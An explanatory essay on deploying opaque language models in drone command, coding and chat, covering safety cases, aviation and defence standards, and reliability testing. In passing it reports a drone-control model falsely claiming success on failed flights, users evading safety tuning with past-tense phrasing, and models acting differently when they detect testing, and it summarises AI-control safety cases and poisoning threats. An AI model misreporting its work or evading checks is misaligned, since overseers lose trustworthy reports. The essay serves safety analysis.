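# Deploying language models in chatbots, coding tools, drones and weapons before their inner workings are understood

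## What is not understood about a language model

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune to follow instructions. Nobody, including the companies that make these models, can yet fully explain how they produce their outputs. More than a billion people use them through chatbots, and programmers use them to write much of the world's new software. Armies use them to help choose targets, and engineers are building them into systems that direct armed drones.

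Engineers call language models opaque because people can observe their output but cannot explain their internal steps well enough to predict their behaviour in new cases. The opacity comes from how developers make the models.

### How developers make a model

A neural network is a very long calculation. Software first turns the input text into numbers. Each unit, or "neuron", multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "the drone flew back to", a decent model gives "base" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

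Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. In pre-training, software runs existing text through the network, compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It does this for billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

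Developers then tune the base model. They may train it further on a chosen set of examples, or have people rate its outputs and adjust the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can replace the human raters by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program to see whether it works. These methods all change the same weights, and nobody writes in a rule such as "ask when an order is unclear" at any stage. Developers can only reward outputs that look as if the model followed such a rule. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describing how this differs from ordinary engineering.

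A finished model turns text into more text, and some versions also take in images or sound. Developers make an agent, which can act, by running the model in a loop. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe a loop they built for drones at the University of California, Irvine. Their program sends the model a mission request and descriptions of the available tools, such as "take off" or "fly to this point". The model outputs a request to use one of them. The program checks the request, passes the command to the drone's autopilot, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the mission is over. The model keeps only the text of the conversation between turns. A coding agent uses the same kind of loop, with tools for editing files and running programs.

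An agent's closing message is predicted text, like the rest of its output, so it is weak evidence of what happened. Ramos Silva and Burke found that the model had reported success for 62 of 124 failed drone flights. They traced 28 of these false reports to a message from their own server. The message was most often the word "success", which the server returned when it had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved.

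### The contrast with conventional software

People write each instruction in a conventional program for a reason, and some industries require that reason to be documented. The strictest well-known example is DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that where a failure could bring down an aircraft, engineers must trace every system requirement through more detailed software requirements to source code and test cases, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a fault in the certification even if it works perfectly.

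If software is required to warn the crew when fuel falls below a set level, an inspector can ask to see the lines of code that compare the fuel reading with that level and the test that checks them. Most commercial software falls far short of this standard, and old programs contain many lines that no current employee could justify. But each line still has a definite meaning that someone with enough time and money could work out. A single weight in a language model has no such meaning. It may affect outputs about drones, recipes and French grammar, because the network spreads what it has learned over many neurons.

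The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, says in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design. In a learned system, the links from requirements down to implementation "are broken". The FAA's example is a network whose thousands of weights do basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher requirement. Language models have billions of weights or more. The FAA wants new methods of assurance, and experience from low-risk uses before riskier ones, but it does not conclude that learned systems must stay out of aircraft.

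The agency also distinguishes systems that keep learning while in use from those that have stopped learning. Most language models in today's products are of the second kind, because their weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Constant change therefore does little to explain why they are hard to understand. An engineer with access to the weights can copy a model and print every number in it, and still have no explanation of its outputs.

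### Specification, explanation and prediction

People who say that nobody understands language models may mean that nobody has written down what counts as correct behaviour, that nobody can explain the computation inside, or that nobody can predict the output for a new input. Each of these gaps can exist without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats predictability and understandability as separate properties of military AI.

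Consider an operator who supervises five drones and says "Return to base" without naming one of them.

Suppose an operator of five drones gives an order without naming a drone, and an ordinary program applies it to the drone addressed last. Any programmer can read the program's code and predict exactly what it will do. But nobody has specified what it should do. The operator may have meant all five drones, or the safest response may be to ask which ones the operator meant. Until someone decides, the program cannot fail a test, because there is no required behavior to test it against.

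A language model could replace the program, with a written requirement that it output a question to the operator whenever an order lacks a name. If it does so every time over many thousands of such orders, from the same operators in the same conditions, engineers can predict with some confidence what it will do with the next one, though no one can say which part of the calculation produces the question. Gardeners are in a similar position. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, remarks in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) that a tomato seed dependably yields a tomato plant, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The engineers' prediction is reliable only while new orders resemble the old ones. If a new operator has a different accent, or an operator uses slang that never came up before, the record is a poor guide and engineers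 have no explanation to use instead.

Prediction can also fail when the requirement is clear and every line of the program can be inspected. Suppose exactly one drone in a group must return, and each drone runs a short conventional program that waits a moment, then turns for home unless another drone has radioed that it is already returning. Which drone goes home still depends on delays of a few milliseconds, and if a radio message gets lost, two may go. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* describes a milder form of this in drone swarms, where individual aircraft can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the requirement applies to the single drone or the group.

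With language models all three gaps tend to occur together, and closing one does not close the others. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the same situation as the one above. Its tests include orders with the drone's name deleted, to imitate an overloaded operator. A speech recogniser transcribes the order, and a small language model turns the transcript into a structured command. The paper specifies much of what the model may output. The action must be one of 13, such as INSPECT or LAND, and the addressee must be one of nine drones or groups. An unclear action becomes UNKNOWN and prompts a question to the operator, and critical commands such as ABORT need confirmation. But for an order with no clear addressee, the policy lists three possible responses without ranking them: highlighting on the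 screen, asking a question, or inferring the addressee from context. This is a small omission, but the example above depends on it.

The best configuration tested by Ameri and colleagues identified both the action and the addressee correctly for about 70 per cent of commands in clean synthetic speech, and for about 63 per cent with background noise. Some errors came from the speech recogniser, which often wrote "read" for "red" or "too" for "two". A misread command does not always lead to a wrong flight, because the system executes an order only if a confidence score passes a threshold. But the language model itself produces that score, so the safeguard is as opaque as the model. The fixed list of 13 actions is not opaque in this way, because ordinary code can enforce it.

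Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow each step but there are far too many steps to follow. It is opaque in principle if no one, including its developers, is in a position to understand it, for instance because nobody can identify what its inner layers represent. Wood and Rebera consider language models opaque in both ways. "In principle" may be too strong, since they also apply it to systems whose mathematics nobody has worked out yet, and research could change that. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on model internals has so far produced only partial explanations, and only of fairly simple processes. Developers also lack a systematic theory for predicting which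 forms of reasoning will appear in a model of a given size, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026).

A language model's output is hard to predict partly because software commonly picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Ramos Silva and Burke warn that the same request can therefore produce different drone commands. Developers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token. This makes the answer to an input they have already tried more repeatable, but it doesn't help them predict the answer to a new input, even one that differs only slightly. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which users got past a model's safety tuning by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

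### One model, many products

A chatbot's reply, a computer program and an order to a drone are all text, and a model trained on a vast range of text can produce any of them. Products differ mostly in the software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses GPT-5 as its example of a model and describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A new use can require little adaptation. Ramos Silva and Burke connected 22 models (counting two settings of one model separately) to drones through one interface, and neither their server nor their control loop contained code for any particular model. Many of these were general-purpose models from commercial providers.

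*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) lists Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to Anthropic's Claude model, and OpenAI's work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

A fault in a language model is present in every product that uses the model. If tuning has left a model prone to output a confident guess when an instruction is ambiguous, a chatbot may give advice about the wrong train, a coding agent with the same weights may delete the wrong file, and a drone controller may send the wrong aircraft. The surrounding software may catch the error in one product and miss it in another, so the harm may differ. Changing supplier may not remove the fault, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to evidence that separately developed models process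 information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. One advantage of shared faults is that an army can learn from those that chatbot users discover. However, the developer may not know everywhere its model is used, and repairing a model already in service disrupts the work that depends on it.

### Earlier image-recognition networks

Armies used opaque neural networks before they used language models. Wood and Rebera write that until 2022, most deployed AI consisted of narrow systems built for one task. A typical example is an image classifier, for which people label many pictures "tank", "truck" or "bus", and training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the labels. The weights of a large classifier are no easier to interpret than those of a language model, and its mistakes can be just as hard to foresee.

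An image-recognition network has a much narrower task than a language model. Its output comes from a short fixed list, and each test picture has a label giving the right answer, so engineers have at least a rough specification and can count how often the network mistakes a bus for a tank. Boulanin explains that older systems detect separate objects, whereas newer models that handle both text and images can describe how people and objects in a scene relate to one another, and can offer possible reasons why, say, several people are running towards something. That could help a weapon tell civilians or wounded soldiers from fighters. But these descriptions are far harder to check, because several may be reasonable for the same scene and there is no label to show which one a commander should act on.

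For either kind of network, the consequences of an error depend on who or what acts on the output. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the same error could lead directly to an attack. Users could not reliably prevent this by restricting where the weapon operates, since they may not know which mistakes the system is liable to make.

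## How a safety case works, and whether it requires understanding

In many industries, the makers of a dangerous system must write a safety case before it enters service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Defence Standard 00-056, requires contractors to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" of this kind. A safety case can leave parts of a system unexplained if other evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe, but people disagree about how much of a language model it could leave unexplained.

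### The parts of a safety case

Suppose an infantry commander has five drones. Four carry only cameras, and the fifth also carries a small munition. The commander speaks an order, such as "Red Two, look at the bridge, everyone else come home". A speech recogniser transcribes it, a language model turns the transcript into a task for each drone, and ordinary software passes the tasks to the autopilots. Engineers call software that does this job an orchestrator. The armed drone attacks only targets the commander has approved on a screen.

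Engineers writing a safety case for this orchestrator would first define its use and operating conditions: up to five named drones, trained users giving orders in English, a limit on background noise, a mapped area and a working radio link. The case would cover the orchestrator rather than the language model, because a general-purpose model has no single use against which to judge its safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare this with aircraft. Regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

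The next step is to identify the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to harm. A task may go to the wrong drone, or to the right drone with the wrong target. The model may add an action nobody ordered, or leave out an order to stop. The commander may receive a false report of success, as happened in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests. The British standard also covers harm from functions that work as designed. For example, if four drones return as ordered, the troops may lose sight of an approaching vehicle.

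Somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of an accident with its probability to give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. An accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and it counts as a medium risk even at the "improbable" level, which generally means less than one in a million. Engineers can take the risk off the scale only by eliminating the hazard, which training and warnings don't do. British practice sets no single numerical limit. If a risk is intolerable, the contractor must reduce it whatever the cost. If it is tolerable, the contractor must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A named official, not the contractor, judges whether the risk has been reduced far enough.

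The unit of measurement affects how rare an error sounds. For a force that gives 200 orders a day, one wrong task in 1,000 orders means one every five days on average.

The engineers then break the main claim, that the orchestrator is acceptably safe, into smaller claims that evidence can support. One might be that no drone attacks a target the commander did not approve. The evidence could include a few lines of ordinary code that block unapproved attacks, tests of that code, and flight trials. The UK Ministry of Defence requires diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The language model's confidence score would not count as separate evidence.

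An independent reviewer tries to refute the argument. The reviewer might point out that the approval screen shows a target number instead of a picture, so a tired commander could approve the wrong building. The engineers must then answer the objection, change the system or narrow the claim. Under the British standard, any independent auditor works for the ministry, not the contractor, and contractors must use methods that can find evidence against their own case. The standard applies equally to off-the-shelf products, but an auditor of a commercial language model may have difficulty because the developer may keep the training data and weights secret.

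Contractors must also revise the safety case after every change and compare it with what happens in service. A new version of the language model would count as a change, even if the developer described it as an improvement.

### What existing standards require of software

Engineers can predict how often a type of bearing will break from how often it has broken before, but they have no such record for a new piece of software. The US Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Slides from a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe one cautious response, in which engineers analysing possible accidents assume that the software always fails.

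MIL-STD-882E therefore uses a different method for software, setting the amount of checking by how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. The table applies the standard's rules to the orchestrator for hazards that could kill someone.

| Arrangement | Control category | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator commands the drones, and nobody can reliably step in before an accident | Autonomous | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
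| The orchestrator commands the drones, but independent safeguards have time to step in | Semi-autonomous | The same |
| A person must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | Redundant fault tolerant | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| The orchestrator only offers information, and avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it | Influential | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |

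Giving a supervisor time to press a stop button does not reduce the required work. Requiring the commander to complete each command reduces it only if several independent safeguards back up that requirement, and one approval button would probably not qualify. Under the first two arrangements engineers must analyse the code, but they could analyse a language model's code and learn very little, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

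The same problem arises under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that requires engineers to trace code to requirements. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) checked each of the standard's objectives against a neural network with fixed weights. They concluded that nobody can meet the traceability objectives for such a network.

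Dmitriev and colleagues found another requirement that a network can meet without providing the intended assurance. DO-178C requires engineers to check which parts of the code their tests have run. In a conventional program, different inputs follow different branches, and a branch that no test reaches may contain a function nobody asked for. A typical network has hardly any branches, so almost every input runs the same calculation. Dmitriev and colleagues cite work in which a single random input ran 100 per cent of the code. Running all of a network's code in tests therefore provides almost no evidence about unintended behaviour.

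Storing the weights as a data file would not avoid the problem. DO-178C allows such files, but engineers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for large networks.

They nevertheless found a way to certify some networks. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At level D the standard sets no objectives for detailed, low-level requirements. If engineers treat the trained network as a set of those requirements, they can meet every objective that remains. The network is still just as hard to trace, but it passes because the standard demands less where a failure would do little harm. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt at level C, for a network that recognises airport signs. It lists objectives that the traceability problem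 affects, finds no relevant measure of test coverage for the network, and notes that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency contains no corresponding objectives. A regulator could therefore approve the classifier under newer rules that omit those objectives, but would then need another reason to think the network contains no unintended functions.

A European report on neural networks in aviation, quoted by Zietsman, calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman attributes much of the difficulty to output that varies when testers repeat an input. This variation is probably the smaller part of the problem for language models, because developers can remove most of it and still be unable to trace a requirement to particular weights.

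The UK Ministry of Defence already allows for this. In a note in its standard, it accepts that contractors may be unable to trace requirements through to software that uses machine learning. They must then provide "alternative arguments", but the note does not prescribe what those should contain. In the United States, a speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI and was under revision. The version now in force is an amended edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Carmakers have a newer document written for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. The British standards body's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies parts of it to a network that detects objects on the road, a much narrower task than interpreting free-form speech.

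### Five claims for the drone orchestrator

If engineers cannot trace the orchestrator's behaviour to its requirements, they need an alternative argument. It would have to establish five claims:

1. The system's conditions of use are defined.
2. Within those conditions, it fails rarely enough.
3. No harmful behaviour lies hidden that the tests missed.
4. A person or another component catches failures in time.
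5. An enemy cannot induce failures.

The conditions of use are easy to define for a sensor that works between two temperatures, but much harder to define for a system that accepts speech, because "orders in English from trained users" includes slang, half-finished sentences and corrections shouted over gunfire. The engineers could restrict commanders to a list of set phrases. The claim would then be simple to state and check, but a conventional program could handle the phrases too, so the engineers would have little reason to use a language model.

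To show that failures are rare enough, the engineers need a target. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that safety engineers use for protective functions such as emergency shutdowns. At the lowest level, the function fails in 1 to 10 per cent of the cases where it has to act, and at the highest, in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. The best configuration in Ameri and colleagues' tests misread about 30 per cent of commands in clean speech. These figures are not directly comparable, since many misread commands would be harmless or would prompt a question. But if the target were one wrong task in 10,000 orders and the model misread three orders in ten, the rest of the system would have to catch all but one of every 3,000 misreadings.

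A model with a low failure rate in tests may still have harmful behaviour that the tests missed. For example, it might act on "abort" correctly in every test but ignore it after an exchange longer than any the testers tried. Engineers check conventional programs for code that no test has run, partly to find surprises of this kind, but this check fails for neural networks. They could instead look for the behaviour with more varied tests or in the model's internal computations. They could also make it harmless, for instance by sending the word "abort" straight to the autopilots, bypassing the model.

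The commander and the surrounding software must catch failures in time. Ordinary code can refuse an attack on any target the commander has not approved, and nobody needs to understand the model to trust that check. The code cannot determine which of two bridges the commander meant, so a person has to catch that error. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). Wood and Rebera add that a person with formal authority to step in may not understand the situation well enough or may act too slowly. For hazards that could kill someone, MIL-STD-882E advises against relying on procedures and training alone, so instructing commanders to look carefully at the screen would not be enough.

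The claim about enemies needs separate evidence because a failure rate is an average over ordinary orders, and an enemy will choose unusual inputs. If a particular phrase causes the one misreading in a million, an enemy who discovers it can broadcast it repeatedly. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn about the supply chain, since someone who tampers with a civilian model's data or weights may also affect the military products built on it. The British standard requires contractors to treat unauthorised electronic interference as a possible cause of hazards, so the safety case must cover such attacks.

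### Safety cases for advanced models

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write them, both for their own decisions and for regulators. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) identified four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it even if it tried, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

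Only some of these arguments suit the orchestrator. One of its drones is armed, so nobody could argue that it is unable to do serious harm. The argument from safeguards fits best, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what goes on inside the model. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through this argument for a hypothetical agent inside an AI company. One team builds a version of the agent designed to steal data, and the company measures how often its safeguards catch the theft. If the safeguards reliably catch a model built to misbehave, they should also catch one that misbehaves for reasons nobody foresaw. This inference depends on the team being at least as good at finding gaps in the safeguards as the real model would be.

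*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sketches the argument from trustworthiness. It describes training a model to be honest by having AI systems argue against each other, and sets out what would have to be true for the model to stay honest in use. Several of those conditions are still open research problems. In a 2025 report, Anthropic went beyond sketches and assessed its own models. It judged the risk that they would sabotage people's work to be very low but not zero. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report.

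Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without the discipline it requires. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West write that society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. This sets a threshold, and a safety case then shows whether a particular system meets it. They take this approach from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also held that in a democracy, engineers should only measure the risk and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide whether to accept it.

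Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for instance, refers to a target "set based on a safety case", although a safety case should test a system against a target that already exists. Other proposals aim to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. The companies therefore decide for themselves how many deaths are acceptable. Their use of familiar safety terms may also lead military officials to believe that a system meets established standards when it does not.

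Their complaint about vague targets is hard to answer. An orchestrator that sent its armed drone to the wrong building once a week would never cause a large-scale catastrophe, so it could pass a safety case that ruled out only "large-scale catastrophe". But the contrast with older standards is less sharp than they suggest. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts estimates in words where numbers are impractical, and the US Department of Defense doesn't consider failure probabilities a sufficient measure of software risk. Both make up for the missing numbers with detailed analysis of how the software works, which is largely unworkable for a language model. AI companies have neither the numbers nor the analysis, so their position is weaker than that of a conventional software supplier who also lacks a failure rate.

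Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many of the companies' concerns, such as a model undermining its own safeguards, as speculation that has little to do with safety engineering. This goes too far, because a model that hides failed tasks from its commander is a hazard in the ordinary sense. A traditional safety case can include it once someone has described the use and the harm.

The AI Now Institute supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence can justify them. It also insists that experts assess such systems in each specific use rather than in the abstract. By that rule, the lack of evidence for a system that selects people to attack does not settle whether using a drone to photograph bridges is justified.

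### Whether a good record is enough

A safety case must show that serious harm is unlikely enough in a stated use. Some argue that this does not require understanding the system, because people can measure how often it fails without knowing how it works. Society already accepts such evidence for medicines and human workers. They conclude that it should accept a language model with a good enough record on the same terms.

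The philosopher Alex John London made the comparison with medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. London argues that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation, partly because medical explanations have often turned out to be wrong. For example, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning of sudden death, so it was plausible that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. But in a large American trial in the late 1980s, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

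The comparison with drugs is a better argument for testing than for deploying language models. Modern drugs reach patients after controlled trials, in which researchers give some people the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, and compare the results. Few AI products go through anything similar. A drug also stays the same molecule, and a company that altered it could not keep the old approval. The bodies of next year's patients will work much like those of this year's. A developer, by contrast, may replace a language model within months, and Wood and Rebera point out that reviewers may not finish examining one version before the next makes it obsolete. Language models used in war also face adversaries. An army's enemies will search for orders that its orchestrator misreads, while no one is searching for the rare patient whom aspirin will harm.

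London's argument still holds against much of this, because London asks for evidence from the particular use. It would support a fixed version of the orchestrator that testers had tried with real commanders in realistic noise, but not the next version or use by a different army.

The comparison with people looks stronger at first, because armies trust lieutenants without inspecting their brains. They train lieutenants, examine them, watch them on exercises and give them more authority as they do well, and they could treat a model in the same way. One objection is that an officer can question a lieutenant after an error and punish negligence. Questioning a model produces more predicted text, which need not describe the calculation that led to the error, and there is no obvious way to punish a model. This objection is stronger on responsibility than on safety, because people also often give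 wrong accounts of their own reasons, and punishment after an accident does not protect the people already hurt.

A better reply is that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Commanders know from experience with other people that a tired lieutenant may mishear a number or forget a message. Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI systems fail in "distinctly and unpredictably different" ways, and they reject average human performance as a measure of safety. Suppose a lieutenant and an orchestrator each get one order in 100 wrong. The lieutenant's mistakes may send a camera to the next bridge along, while some of the model's may send the armed drone to a hospital. Comparing their error rates would not reveal this difference. A fault in the model also affects every unit that uses it, rather than just the one platoon affected by a lieutenant's bad habit.

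In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes on military ethics, argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. Explanations help soldiers in the field less, and may even harm them by making the system seem more trustworthy than it is. With Rebera, Wood has since argued that soldiers of good character and trained judgment can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand, as long as they know a minimum about what the systems do. Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a resource that can run out, which is a reason not to ask a commander to approve hundreds of tasks a day.

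Wood is probably right that a commander under fire has little use for an account of a model's weights. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists "understanding" among the principles for military AI, and a commander can understand when to distrust a system without knowing how it computes its output. But someone has to tell the commander when to distrust it. If the designers do not know which orders the model is likely to misread, they cannot list them in the training manual, and the commander has no basis for doubting the model until an error appears on the screen.

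A good record can therefore support the claim that failures are rare, as long as the conditions and the model stay the same. It supports the claims about hidden behaviour and enemies much less, because both concern inputs missing from the record. Understanding the model would help with those claims. Without that understanding, engineers can limit what the model can do. If all five drones carried only cameras, and ordinary code kept them inside a safe area and away from each other, a misread order would usually just waste a flight. The safety case could then rest mostly on code that engineers can inspect. With an armed drone, code can still block a target that the commander has not approved, but it cannot detect when the commander has approved a wrong target because the model put it on the screen.

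## What testing can and cannot show

The claim that the drone orchestrator fails rarely enough looks the easiest to test of the five in its safety case. Engineers give the system many orders and count how many it gets wrong. If it gets none wrong, they can quickly calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the orchestrator gets each order wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it handles n orders in a row correctly is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100, it gets 10 in a row correct about 90 per cent of the time, so engineers learn almost nothing from such a run. It gets 300 in a row correct only about 5 per cent of the time, so engineers who see this have good reason to think that p is lower than one in 100.

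After n tests without a failure, testers find an upper bound p on the failure rate by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). They can then state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. For large n, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true rate were at or above p, n tests would all pass at most one time in 20.

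The table applies the formula to a force that gives its orchestrator 200 orders a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean orders needed | Time at 200 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 41 years |

These numbers assume no failures. A single failure raises the requirement for the one-in-1,000 claim from about 3,000 orders to about 4,700. A system that only just meets its target will nearly always fail the test. An orchestrator that errs on average once in 1,000 orders has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a mistake, while one that errs a tenth as often has about a 75 per cent chance.

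Aviation sets a far stricter target for airliners, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the same formula, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure to support it, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system that met the target would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The target exempts software faults, and they thought this exemption unreasonable when regulators put numbers on other risks.

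Their paper and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) make the general argument that testing cannot establish such rates for software. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

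Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after such a short test must have expected about that many before the test began.

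For conventional software, engineers get some of that earlier confidence from simple designs, code they have read and requirements they can trace. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this evidence supported only modest claims. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini still warned that expensive analyses of this kind are "so often wrong". A language model offers much less of this evidence, so its safety case must depend more on tests.

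Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Tests tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

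The orchestrator is in one way easier to test than a flight control system, because it receives a few hundred orders a day rather than ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish even very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than it runs in service. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so 30,000 test orders might take an afternoon. It is much harder to make those orders resemble the ones commanders will give.

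### What the formula assumes

A program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a failure rate measured in one setting to calculate the rate in another. Engineers can sample the whole range of readings for a program that reads two sensors, but nobody can list everything a frightened soldier might say into a radio. Ameri and colleagues tested their drone commands with synthetic speech, and even 30,000 such orders without a failure would mainly show how the system handles synthetic voices. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in real use.

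The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers write 30 orders and give each one to the model 100 times. If the model misreads an order because of its wording, it will probably misread it nearly every time. The testers then have something closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and can rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Long conversations cause a similar problem, because one wrong drone name near the start can cause errors in the next ten orders.

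Engineers can't assume that having several models check one another will let them run fewer trials, because the models may fail on the same inputs. If three models each misread one order in 1,000, and their errors were independent, two or more would misread the same order only about three times in a million. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming this independence. They describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of the same program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in the next more likely. An order mumbled over engine noise, for example, is hard for every model. If all three models misread the same orders, a majority vote among them would be no more accurate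 than one model alone.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time again. A repair to a conventional program may change only a few lines, which engineers can inspect, but after a language model is trained further, they cannot assume that any of the old results still hold. An army could keep using a fixed copy of the model, but that copy would still have any faults the developer had since repaired. If it adopted each new release instead, it would have to start the record again each time, and a record that takes 150 days of real orders to collect may be out of date by the time it is complete.

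Finally, someone has to decide whether each trial succeeded. If a billion chatbot users send three messages each, the model has had 3 billion trials, which matches the number of hours the aviation standard requires. But people check only a tiny fraction of the replies, and many questions have no single right answer. Graders also make mistakes. If a model fails once in 1,000 replies and graders wrongly fail one good reply in 200, they will report about five false failures for every real one.

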